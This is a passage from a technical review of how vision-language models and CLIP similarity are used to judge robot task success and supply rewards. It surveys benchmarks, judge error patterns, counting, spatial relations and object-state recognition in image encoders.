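The model ends by giving every possible next word a number $z$, and the numbers for "yes" and "no" yield a probability:

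$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

A judge can therefore supply a goal score as well as a verdict. *TOPReward* (2026) builds its score from such probabilities, without training on robot data. On 279 recorded attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 93.9% of the time with the model Qwen3-VL-8B, and 96.5% with a larger version. An older method scores an attempt by how well the model's progress estimates follow the order of the frames. It reached 72.8% with the same 8B model, so the scoring method can matter as much as the choice of model.

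### The same encoder with and without pooling

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested whether the extra processing makes a difference when the image encoder stays the same. The test used the What's Up photographs of household objects. For each pair of left and right photographs, a model had to score the correct caption higher for both, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. CLIP's score was the cosine, and LLaVA's was the probability of "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the caption.

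| Model | Left-right pairs correct |
|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine | 1.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA's training data with hard negatives | 1.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned to use patch vectors with position codes | 22.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by a cheaper method | 68.9% |
| The same, given only the pooled vector | 8.7% |

The frozen patch vectors evidently contain enough information to tell left from right. But as with the method that locates each object's centre, the positions may come from the order in which the language model receives the patches.

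The last row is relevant to the dispute over what pooling loses, because a whole language model, trained on ordinary pictures and questions, could not recover left and right from the pooled vector. This is stronger evidence of a loss than the failure of cosine similarity, but it doesn't show that the information is gone, because Koishigarina and colleagues recovered some of it from pooled embeddings after training on half of the same photographs.

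The improvement doesn't depend on answering in words. Li, Koh and Du retrained generative models to produce embeddings, and these models still did better than CLIP under cosine similarity. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the processing before the comparison. Judging a robot's attempt is harder than these tests, which used single photographs of stationary objects, and even on these LLaVA got only 52.4% of the "on" and "under" pairs right.

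### Full marks for a closed drawer

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. A judge sees the video and the instruction and gives a score from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. The measure is the average distance between the judge's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert\hat r_i-r_i\rvert$$

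Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the team used them to create many examples of failure. They either cut the video short or kept it whole and changed the instruction to a task the robot had done only partly or not at all. Another 1,000 recordings, including some natural failures, came from RoboArena, a project in which people test robots and score the results.

The lowest errors were 0.665 for RoboReward 8B, which the team had trained for this purpose, 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.811 for GPT-5. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. GPT-5 mini's lead over the larger GPT-5 may partly reflect how the test was built. GPT-5 mini helped plan the changed instructions and filtered out examples whose scores didn't match its judgment, and the people who checked the remaining examples saw its explanations. Examples that GPT-5 mini would misjudge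 were therefore more likely to be removed.

The individual mistakes are easy for a person to spot. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained to reason about robots, had an average error of 0.906. In one video the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. In another attempt the drawer did open, but the model gave 2 out of 5, and its description ended before the pull. It also gave full marks to an attempt to place a toy monkey on a towel, although the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel in the last frame.

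Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. The resulting score can be at the wrong end of the scale, and a robot that learns from such scores may repeat its failures.

### Thirteen judges on fourteen sources

A judge can do well on one laboratory's recordings by learning that laboratory's habits. To test for this, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. Thirteen judges each answered whether an attempt had succeeded.

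The team reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, for which chance is 50%. The judge RoboFAC-7B shows why this matters. On 30 failures and 30 successes, it called all the failures and 28 of the successes failures, so its balanced accuracy was

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{30}{30}+\tfrac{2}{30}\right)=53.3\%$$

The judge's original test set had 960 failures and 244 successes. The same behaviour on that set would give an ordinary accuracy of 81.1%, close to the published 80.6%.

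The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for five of the judges. The first column averages the 13 sources that contain both outcomes.

| Judge | Average | Staged grasping and placing errors | RoboArena | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77 | 90 | 72 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75 | 95 | 70 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 85 | 73 | 54 |
| RoboReward 8B | 62 | 82 | 69 | 50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51 | 53 | 50 | 50 |

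No judge scored above 60% on assembly, in which a person steers a robot arm to insert and remove small parts on a task board. With only 124 assembly clips, sampling error could shift a score by about nine points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. In later runs, Gemma reached 61% on the same clips, and 65% when everything outside the decisive region was blacked out. A majority vote of the three best judges got only 55%.

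Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when success depends on which object visibly moved, and badly when it depends on physical contact, such as whether the gripper's jaws have closed on something. The scores fit this conclusion but don't show that contact is the cause. The team based the distinction on examples it inspected and did not label the attempts by the kind of evidence needed to judge them. Assembly also involves small parts and an unfamiliar task board, either of which could confuse a judge.

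Outside their training data, all five specialised judges scored below the general models they were built from. RoboReward 8B, the best judge on its own benchmark, averaged 61.9% here, while its base model averaged 67.5%. The specialised training apparently taught it something specific to its own benchmark's recordings.

### When the evidence is unclear

FailBench includes 30 kitchen episodes, all scripted to fail. Gemini 3 Flash identified 12 of the failures in the main test and 17 in a rerun, and passed the rest as successes. Gemma identified 22.

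The team read some of the reasoning traces behind Gemma's mistakes. In one kitchen episode, the gripper dropped an apple, which never reached the bowl, but Gemma wrote that an apple was clearly visible inside it. In another attempt, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table, and Gemma answered "success". The trace for a failed attempt to stack objects ends, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." Gemma seems to default to "success" unless it finds proof of failure. More reasoning alone is unlikely to fix this, since the traces averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

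This reading comes from an informal inspection of one model, and other judges tend to err towards failure. *OSCAR* (2026) tested its judge on 100 real recordings, and the judge correctly identified 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. RoboFAC-7B labelled nearly everything a failure. Asking a question therefore doesn't inherently bias a judge towards success, but anyone who uses a judge needs to measure its error rates on successes and failures separately.

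### Familiar robots and unfamiliar ones

The judge *RoboJev* shows how much a score can depend on the robot. Chen (2026) trained it on 52,598 recordings, updating only the language model and keeping the image encoder frozen. It receives ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, and returns the probability of success. Chen tested it on 268 new recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in the training data, and on 459 recordings from laboratory and robot setups that do not. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent at a threshold of 0.5.

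| Judge | Main-camera frames | Familiar robot | Unseen laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| Its base model | 10 | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| Its base model | 4 | 87.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9 | 73.9 |

With identical inputs, the specialised training added about seven points on the familiar robot and nothing on the unfamiliar ones. RoboJev's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the familiar robot is within sampling error, and Astra was given only four frames, with none from the other cameras. The extra frames may help a little, because the base model scored two points higher on the unfamiliar robots with ten frames than with four, although its prompt wording also changed. The two judges also aren't fully independent, because Astra helped label some of RoboJev's training data.

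RoboJev is better at ranking unfamiliar attempts than at deciding whether they succeeded. A randomly chosen success from the unseen setups outscored a randomly chosen failure 89% of the time, but the probabilities were often too low, so some successes fell below the threshold. Someone using such a judge in a new laboratory could probably improve its verdicts by labelling some local attempts and using them to adjust the threshold.

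*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a newer test that also includes GPT-6 Astra. The team collected 1,101 recordings, some cut off halfway, of 90 tasks that their own judge, Yuheng-27B, had not been trained on. They divided the progress scale into thirds for failure, partial success and success, and checked whether each judge's final estimate fell in the correct third. GPT-6 Astra was right 80.9% of the time, Yuheng-27B 78.7% and RoboReward 8B 57.3%. Half of the recordings are failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would score about 50%.

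The inputs were also unequal, since Astra and Yuheng received frames from a successful demonstration, each marked with its degree of progress, while RoboReward received only the instruction. Like a goal picture for CLIP, the reference frames show a judge what "done" looks like in that scene. Astra's progress estimates were off by 9.4 percentage points on successful attempts and 14.1 on failed ones, so failures remain harder to judge even with a demonstration for comparison.

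### How judges compare with CLIP

None of these robot benchmarks scores plain CLIP similarity alongside the judges. The closest comparison is in *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small neural network on top of CLIP to detect failures and tested it on three sets of real recordings that were not in its training data. The table gives ordinary accuracy, in percent, at judging whether an action succeeded.

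| Judge | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a trained classifier | 42 | 51 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, no robot training | 80 | 77 | 79 |
| Guardian | 86 | 77 | 85 |

Guardian is a generative model trained on the same failures as the CLIP classifier. The large gap between them supports the case for judges, but the classifier doesn't measure the cosine between an image and a goal sentence. It learned its own rule from one set of recordings, and that rule may not have transferred to the new ones. Ni and colleagues' robots learned far more from a model that compares videos than from CLIP, but that result doesn't show how often each model's verdicts were right. A direct test would apply the cosine and a judge to the same final frames.

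### Where the remaining errors come from

When a judge wrongly accepts a peg that is not fully inserted, the patch vectors may lack the evidence, or the language model may fail to use it. Veikherman and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart for questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" They took the vectors at the object's patches inside the language model, converted each into a ranking of words, and checked whether the correct colour ranked above the alternatives. They used a simple classifier to combine these rankings across layers and determine whether the evidence was present. By this measure, the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6 and 70.0% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL. After allowing for the classifier's mistakes, they estimated the shares to be at least 77.5% and 61.0%.

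Those questions concern colour, material and shape, which have common names. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Need Words* that when models have no word for a visual detail, they often miss it even though it is still present in their internal vectors. A grasp that is a few millimetres off may be such a detail, since ordinary captions rarely describe one. Neither study tested contact, so it is unknown whether the internal vectors preserve evidence of it.

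Other results suggest that the problem is in the encoder. *Position* (2025) fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL on visual tasks and found substantial gains only when the image encoder was among the parts trained. The gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trained probes at successive stages of several older models and concluded that their encoders captured the arrangement of objects poorly, while their language models lost fine distinctions.

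The robot judges RoboJev and RoboReward both improved on familiar kinds of recordings when trained with their image encoders frozen, so their base models had failed to use some of the information that the encoders already supplied. That failure explains errors on familiar robots better than errors on assembly, where RoboReward remained at chance.

Low resolution may also cause errors, because a peg or a pair of gripper jaws may cover only a few dozen pixels in a view of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues tested a two-step remedy. First, a model receives four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and draws a box around the region that should show the answer. The judge then sees the video cropped to that box, unless the camera moves, in which case it sees the full frame. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points to 79.7%. Cropping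 corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on one simulated source and by 2.3 points on assembly.

Most of this gain probably comes from removing distractions. With Gemma as the judge, full frames gave 76.8%, cropped frames 78.7%, and frames with everything outside the box blacked out 78.4%, even though blacking out the background adds no detail inside the box. Enlarging the crop to the original frame size gave only 77.4%.

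A finer patch grid can still correct some answers. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, studied 567 questions about small details that models got right only after zooming in. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL could not name a purple object until the researchers enlarged the same pixels to cover more patches. Enlarging them added no information from the camera, so the original pixels had been sufficient. Robot judges may lose details in the same way when software shrinks their frames to save time.

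Some recordings don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen asked a person to label 200 videos that robot owners had shared online, and in 65 of them the person could not tell. On the other 135, RoboJev matched the person's label 93.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 92.6%. Much of the remaining difficulty with such videos may be that the camera did not capture the outcome.

Nobody has reported how well people judge the same assembly clips, so we don't know what share of the errors is due to missing evidence. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of FailBench and replaced any clips with wrong or ambiguous labels, which removed some, but not all, of the clips that can't be judged from images. Four of their sources also recorded force or sound. A jump in force or a click might distinguish a fully inserted peg from one that only looks inserted, but the judges received only images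 and the instruction.

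## Whether the encoders register counts

A robot told to put three blocks in a bowl needs a goal score that is higher for three blocks than for two. Word order can't explain a failure here, because "two blocks in the bowl" and "three blocks in the bowl" contain different words. With $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the embeddings of the two pictures, and $y_2$ and $y_3$ for those of the two sentences, the interaction that favours the correct pairings is

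$$e=\tfrac14\,(x_3-x_2)\cdot(y_3-y_2)$$

The average gain in similarity from matching the number word to the number of blocks is close to zero if the image embedding hardly changes with the number of blocks, the text embedding hardly changes with the number word, or both change but in unrelated directions.

### Numbers in web captions

In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss and colleagues (2023) needed captions that state a correct count, and found few. The number in a web caption is often a date, a measurement or an address. They kept captions with a spelled-out number from two to ten, ran an object detector on each picture, and discarded the pair unless the most common kind of object appeared exactly that many times. From LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, this left about 158,000 pairs for "two" (one in 2,500) and about 100 for "ten" (one in four million).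 The filter also discards good pairs when the detector miscounts, so the true rates are probably higher. Above six, people mostly write "many" or "a group of".

In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find phrases like "two dogs" in a sample of LAION-2B captions. They, too, found low counts far more often than high ones. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, though. When they trained an image generator on 10,000 artificial scenes with every count equally common, it drew one sphere correctly every time but ten spheres only 44% of the time.

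Even a correct count adds little to CLIP's training if the nouns alone identify the caption, so Paiss and colleagues gave each counting caption a hard negative, a copy with a different number, and added a second loss to CLIP's usual one. For a picture $x$, its caption $y$ and the altered copy $y'$, the added loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{x\cdot y}}{e^{x\cdot y}+e^{x\cdot y'}}=\log\left(1+e^{-x\cdot(y-y')}\right)$$

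The loss depends only on $x\cdot(y-y')$, so the nouns help only if they interact with the number. Favoring common number words regardless of the picture can still lower the loss. To limit this, the team used about 37,000 pairs for each number from two to six, and all the pairs they had for seven to ten.

CountBench tests whether an encoder registers counts, using 540 web pictures, 60 for each number from two to ten. The encoder chooses among nine captions that differ only in the number, so guessing is right 11.1% of the time.

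| Further training of CLIP ViT-B/32 | Correct number |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| General captions | 32.9% |
| General captions and checked counting captions | 44.3% |
| The same with the added loss, but unchecked counting captions | 49.8% |
| The same with the added loss and checked counting captions | 75.9% |

Training on captions with checked counts raised accuracy by 11 points on its own, and the hard negatives added another 32. These gains support the idea that training lacks contrast much more strongly than the small gains on left and right do. ImageNet accuracy did not fall. But the method may need a lot of data. In *CountCLIP* (2024), a replication with 2,000 counting pictures and batches of five, accuracy started at 27.5% and peaked at 28.9% in one version.

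Ordinary CLIP's 31.7% accuracy on CountBench is nearly three times the guessing rate, so its scores depend to some extent on the number of objects. But CountBench probably overstates this effect, because pictures with high counts are more often flat arrangements, such as a set of icons, and an encoder can learn to associate "ten" with neat rows. Even the retrained CLIP struggled with grids typical of a different count.

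A picture search is closer to what a robot does. When Paiss and colleagues searched for pictures of more than three objects, ordinary CLIP often returned pictures with arbitrary numbers of objects, and the same pictures for several different numbers. For "nine hearts" it returned a picture of eleven hearts with the numeral 9 on it. These are examples rather than measurements, but they suggest that a number in a goal sentence has little influence on which picture scores highest.

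### The number word in the text embedding

The retraining changed both encoders, so its success doesn't show which one was at fault. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, examined text encoders separately. They trained a language model to rebuild a caption from its embedding. The table gives the percentage of captions rebuilt exactly for each form of caption.

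| Form of caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| "a cat" | 3.0 | 33.0 |
| "an orange cat" | 38.2 | 81.8 |
| "two cats" | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| "two orange cats" | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| "a cat and a dog" | 13.4 | 48.4 |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Scores were much lower for captions with numbers, but exact matching is a strict test. The smaller CLIP failed on 97% of captions as simple as "a cat", often because the language model added details, as in "a tarantula in a hand". "Three shrimps" came back as "three of shrimp", which counts as an error although the number is right. An encoder trained only on text also scored zero in the last row, although it rebuilt 37.3% of the captions like "two cats", so the zeros there are weak evidence against CLIP.

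The embedding of a sentence with one number therefore probably keeps at least some information about that number. Garg and Shani did not apply their probes to numbers, but doing so would give a clearer answer.

### From two objects to three in the image embedding

Pooled image embeddings are poorly suited to counting. Uselis and colleagues found that an embedding is roughly a sum of one vector per object. If the sum were exact, adding another identical block would change its length but not its direction, so two identical blocks and three identical blocks would have the same embedding once it is scaled to length one.

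A bowl in the picture makes the number of blocks slightly easier to detect. With perpendicular unit vectors $b$ for a block and $w$ for the bowl, the embedding of $n$ blocks and a bowl points along $nb+w$. This direction turns by about 8 degrees from two blocks to three, but by only 0.6 degrees from nine to ten. A real encoder can do better if its earlier layers record the number before pooling.

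In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 vision encoders on images of dots, rendered spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits, with 100 images of "two" and 100 of "three" for each type. No two photographs of hands differ only in the number of raised fingers, so they paired each "two" with a "three" to minimize the total distance between paired embeddings. For each pair $k$, the difference $\Delta_k$ is the embedding of the "three" minus that of the "two".

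Their measure, direction consistency, checks whether these differences point the same way. For an image type $S$ with $n$ pairs, it is

$$\mathrm{DC}(S)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta_k,\;\hat v_{-k}\big),\qquad \hat v_{-k}=\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\Delta_j$$

Leaving pair $k$ out of the average prevents it from matching itself. A value of 1 means that every step from two to three has the same direction. To see whether the direction carries over to another type $S'$, they compared the average difference $\hat v_S$ from the first type with the differences $\Delta'_t$ in the second:

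$$\mathrm{DC}(S,S')=\frac1{n'}\sum_{t=1}^{n'}\cos\big(\Delta'_t,\;\hat v_S\big)$$

A direction counted as present if its value was significantly higher than for randomly paired images. The tests also covered changes of attribute, such as carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms going from clean to dirty. The table gives the percentage of cases with a significant result, over all 46 encoders.

| Change | Within one type of image | From one type to another |
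|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100 | 46.9 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8 | 44.7 |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Young to old | 100 | 94.6 |
| Dog to horse | 100 | 99.3 |

Nearly every encoder had a consistent direction from two to three fingers and another from two to three spheres, but in about half the cases the test found no relation between the two directions. The same happened with dirt on carpets and dirt in kitchens. The direction between dogs and horses almost always carried over from photographs to sketches, perhaps because the animals keep their shapes in both. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tests of cleanliness, wetness and similar attributes used only 30 images per group and sometimes more types, which makes significance harder to reach. This may partly explain the low figure for wetness.

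The 46.9% also understates how well contrastive encoders do, since only 15 of the 46 encoders are contrastive. In the CLIP model that Sonthalia and colleagues show in detail, the direction from two to three carried over between every pair of types. The next table shows how well directions from each type matched the step from two rendered spheres to three, the case most like blocks in a bowl. A dash means the match was no better than for random pairs.

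| Encoder | Spheres | Dots | Fingers | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained to name objects | 0.46 | 0.05 | – | – |
| DINOv3 (images only) | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.08 | – |
| MAE (images only) | 0.58 | 0.30 | – | – |
| CLIP | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| SigLIP | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

CLIP's image embedding changes consistently with the number, so the first of the three faults is at most partial. The shared part of the change is small, though, since a cosine of 0.29 means that more than 90% of the squared length of a difference is at right angles to the direction from the other type. Three spheres also cover more of the picture than two, so the direction may partly reflect covered area. Area is less likely to explain the match with handwritten digits, because those pictures always contain one symbol.

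*On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025), by the same researchers, found that a single linear direction in an encoder's embeddings could put photographs of crowds in approximate order of size. The best CLIP encoders did about as well at this as the best encoders trained without text. However, ranking crowds doesn't require telling two objects from three, and the 2026 results don't cover counts above three.

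### Matching the number word to the picture

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) points out that one sentence embedding has to classify many different images. If going from two to three shifts the image embedding in a different direction for cups than for fingers, no single direction for "three" fits both. The text encoder could supply one direction for "three cups" and another for "three fingers", but it would have to learn each from captions, and captions with exact numbers are scarce.

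The quantity scenes of Miranda and colleagues directly test the match between image and caption. The table gives group scores in percent for ordinary cosine similarity and for their method, which matches phrases to image crops. Random scoring gives 16.7%.

| Encoder | Cosine | Phrases and crops |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 5.8 | 15.5 |
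| SigLIP 2 | 3.1 | 20.2 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.4 | 19.7 |

A score below chance does not rule out a weak signal, but even the best result is poor. With 1,000 groups, the best score of 20.2 is too far above the chance level of 16.7 to be sampling error, but it fell to 16.5 when an ordinary grammar parser supplied the phrases.

A crop around one red cube shows its colour but not how many cubes there are. To show the number, a crop must contain all the cubes, and in a scene with scattered objects it will usually contain other things too.

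Taking the best crop also turns "two cubes" into a test for at least two cubes, because a picture of three cubes often has a crop with exactly two. This alone would not explain the low scores on swapped captions. If the caption is "two cubes and three spheres" and the picture has three cubes and two spheres, no crop would match "three spheres" for an encoder that could count within crops. The low scores therefore suggest that the encoders count poorly even when the best crop is used.

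The small transformer that Miranda and colleagues trained on the separate patch and word vectors did not solve the problem either. It scored 9.2 with CLIP and 12.1 with Perception Encoder. Its training data were ordinary captions, which seldom require an exact count.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* how patch vectors can together supply a count that no single vector contains. They trained a small generative model on pictures of Go boards with up to 49 black stones, varying the number of white stones so that the covered area would not reveal the number of black ones. A linear probe detected whether each of the 361 patches held a black stone. Adding up the probe's outputs gave the correct count on boards with up to 120 stones, while the model itself never gave a correct count above 49.

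This model isn't contrastive, and the researchers added up its patch vectors themselves, so the result doesn't show that CLIP's patches are as easy to count. But attention pooling lacks this adding step. Its weights always sum to one, so it averages the patch vectors.

### Two cups on the tray

Even perfect counting may not be enough to score the goal "put two cups on the tray". If both cups start on the table beside the tray, the picture contains two cups before, during and after the task. The score has to depend on how many cups are on the tray, which combines a count with a spatial relation.

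If the cups enter the picture one at a time, the score may rise simply because more of the picture shows cups, and it could rise again when the robot adds a third. If the image embedding moves in nearly the same direction from two cups to three as from one to two, a sentence that matches two cups better than one will usually match three better than two. Anyone who plans to use such a score should test it on pictures with one, two and three cups on the tray and check that it peaks at two.

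Using a photograph of the finished tray as the goal avoids the number word, but the score may then also depend on where the cups stand. Detecting the cups and counting them is more direct. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes methods that draw a box or outline around each object matching a prompt and count the detections above a confidence threshold. A robot can do this for the tray area and check whether the count is exactly two.

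Detectors also make mistakes. In tests for *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), the segmentation model SAM 3 counted 12 objects exactly in 90% of clean artificial grids, but only with kinds of object chosen because SAM 3 could detect them. With unselected kinds, it found nothing in 16% of the pictures. Counting two cups should be much easier, provided the detector recognises the cups and neither hides the other from the camera.

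## Whether the image vector moves when a drawer is half open or a grasp is missed

When a robot pulls a drawer only halfway, the picture shows the right objects in the right number, but the drawer is in the wrong state. A goal score can reflect this only if the image embedding differs between a half-open and a fully open drawer, and if part of that difference lies along the direction of the goal.

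### How many pixels change

CLIP's ViT-B/32 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 7 × 7 = 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide. A finer model, ViT-L/14, divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The table shows what happens to one small detail in both models.

| | 224 pixels, 32-pixel patches | 336 pixels, 14-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 49 | 576 |
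| Width of the detail | 7 pixels | 10.5 pixels |
| Its area as a share of one patch | 4.8% | 56% |
| Its area as a share of the image | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Weight of one patch in a plain average | 2.0% | 0.17% |

In the coarse model, the detail is mixed with everything else in its patch. In the finer model, it can dominate a patch, but that patch counts for less in a plain average of all the patches. Finer patches therefore help a method that uses the patch vectors separately more than they help a pooled embedding. This is not a strict limit, because real encoders don't take a plain average and attention could give the important patch more weight, although those weights are the same for every goal sentence.

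In the simulated peg-insertion task that Zhang and colleagues used for Reward-Zero, the peg measures about 2 cm, or 7 pixels at CLIP's resolution. At the same scale, a drawer 30 cm wide and 30 cm deep, seen from above, would show another 15 cm as it went from half open to fully open. That extra area, about 52 by 105 pixels, is 11% of the image, over a hundred times the peg's share. From straight ahead, the same movement would only make the drawer's front look a little larger.

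Large objects dominate the image embedding. *Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025) used rendered pictures of one large object and several small ones, and trained classifiers to name each object from the embedding. For OpenAI's CLIP, the classifier named the large object correctly 99.9% of the time and each small one about 20% of the time. SigLIP did no better on the small objects. The 20% may understate how much the embedding records about small objects, because even a classifier that recognised all three would often name the wrong one if nothing marks which is "first". A second test avoids this problem by finding the single-object picture with the most similar embedding. That picture showed the large object 68% of the time for OpenAI's CLIP and 94% for SigLIP. The paper attributes this to large objects filling more patches.

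### Reward-Zero on drawers, pegs and cubes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a CLIP score rises as a task progresses. With $x_t$ for the embedding of the current image, $x_0$ for that of the starting image and $g$ for that of the goal sentence, their score is

$$\Phi_t=0.7\,x_t\cdot g-0.3\,x_t\cdot x_0$$

The second term is the baseline penalty for resembling the start. The test used ViT-B/32 and six successful simulated attempts at five tasks: two at opening a cabinet drawer, and one each at pushing a cube, stacking a cube, inserting a peg and walking a four-legged robot to a target. Each attempt supplied frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% of completion, which gave three forward steps per attempt and 18 in total.

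The score rose by more than 0.001 on 13 of the 18 steps, or 72%, and from the first frame to the last in all six attempts. But it rose at every step in only two attempts. Random guessing would get at least 13 of 18 steps right about 5% of the time, so the 72% is a rough figure. The best versions of the slower method, in which a model first describes each frame, got 12 steps right, one fewer than CLIP. One problem was that the model described progress that hadn't happened, such as calling a peg "partially inserted" when it was still lying on the table.

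The results by task fit the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues report that the score rose reliably for the drawer and the walking robot, but varied much less for peg insertion and cube stacking. At least one of the three attempts at the first two tasks must have included a step without a rise, because only two of all six attempts rose throughout. Still, the drawer result counts against any blanket claim that CLIP misses changes in a drawer's position.

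The baseline penalty makes the test easier than it looks, however. The gain since the start is

$$\Phi_t-\Phi_0=0.7\,(x_t-x_0)\cdot g+0.15\,\lVert x_t-x_0\rVert^{2}$$

The last term is positive whenever the image embedding has changed in any direction. If the current image has a cosine of 0.95 with the starting image, the term adds 0.015, which is fifteen times the threshold for a correct step. A robot could get the same increase by waving its arm without touching the drawer. The rise from first frame to last is therefore weak evidence that CLIP's embeddings captured the goal, and the test included no failed attempts that could have resolved the question. The penalty may also help explain why Chen and colleagues found CLIP similarity right in only 7% of pairs when they tested it on drawers in a different simulator.

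The learning curves Zhang and colleagues describe are for the four-legged robot, over 2 million training steps. With their score added to the hand-written reward, the robot succeeded more often and trained more steadily than with the hand-written reward alone. These curves don't show whether the score can teach a robot to open a drawer.

It is also unclear which part of the added reward helped. The full formula is

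$$R=r_{\text{base}}+\beta\,\frac{1+\Delta\Phi}{1+e^{-10(\Phi-0.7)}}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the score or its latest change, $\Delta\Phi$ is the latest increase and $\beta$ sets the size of a bonus for being nearly finished. The bonus is meant to switch on as $\Phi$ approaches 0.7. But the CLIP score reaches 0.7 only if the image matches the sentence perfectly and has nothing in common with the start. With more ordinary values, such as a cosine of 0.3 with the goal and 0.9 with the start, $\Phi$ is −0.06 and the fraction is about 0.0005. Under the published default, the bonus would hardly ever matter, so the base term probably did most of the work. The threshold makes more sense for the version that compares two texts.

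### Raw bacon, open doors and half-open doors

CLIP can recognise an object and still get its state wrong, so enlarging the object would not solve the whole problem. In *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on frames from instructional videos in which things get sliced, peeled, melted or fried. For each frame, CLIP chose among ten descriptions, some of which described the same object in another state. It picked the right object 92% of the time and the right state 61% of the time. The dataset has 96 states for 44 kinds of object, or about two each, so an encoder that recognised objects this well but guessed their state would score roughly 42% on state.

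People had drawn a box around the object in 1,736 of the frames. Cropping to that box made the object fill the input, but accuracy fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.2% for CLIP and from 79.1% to 78.9% for SigLIP. If a lack of pixels were the main problem, the crops should have helped at least a little, though the objects may have been fairly large to begin with.

Another reason is that training on captions rarely rewards the model for encoding such details, as with left and right. The caption "bacon in a pan" fits both raw and cooked bacon, and "a kitchen with wooden cabinets" fits the kitchen whether or not a drawer is half open. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) found that CLIP's early layers mostly represent colours and simple patterns, and its later ones objects and then whole scenes, which is what such training would favour.

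Newman and colleagues conclude that CLIP's embeddings lack the information to separate states, but their evidence for this is weaker. In a two-dimensional map of the image embeddings, raw and cooked bacon overlapped, and cropping a picture moved its embedding further than cooking the bacon did. Such a map can hide a consistent direction between states, and Sonthalia and colleagues later found one from cooked to raw in nearly every encoder they tested. CLIP's accuracy also fell to 41% when the wrong descriptions included phrases like "chocolate that is not melted". The pictures hadn't changed, so that drop must come from the text encoder or from how the text and image embeddings are compared.

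The dataset covers only changes that can't be undone, so it has no drawers or doors. Kawaharazuka, Obinata and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task*, tested CLIP on those. They wrote several sentences for each state, such as "open door" and "closed door", and added up the cosines with a weight $w_i$ for each sentence $p_i$:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(x\cdot p_i)=x\cdot\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i\Big)$$

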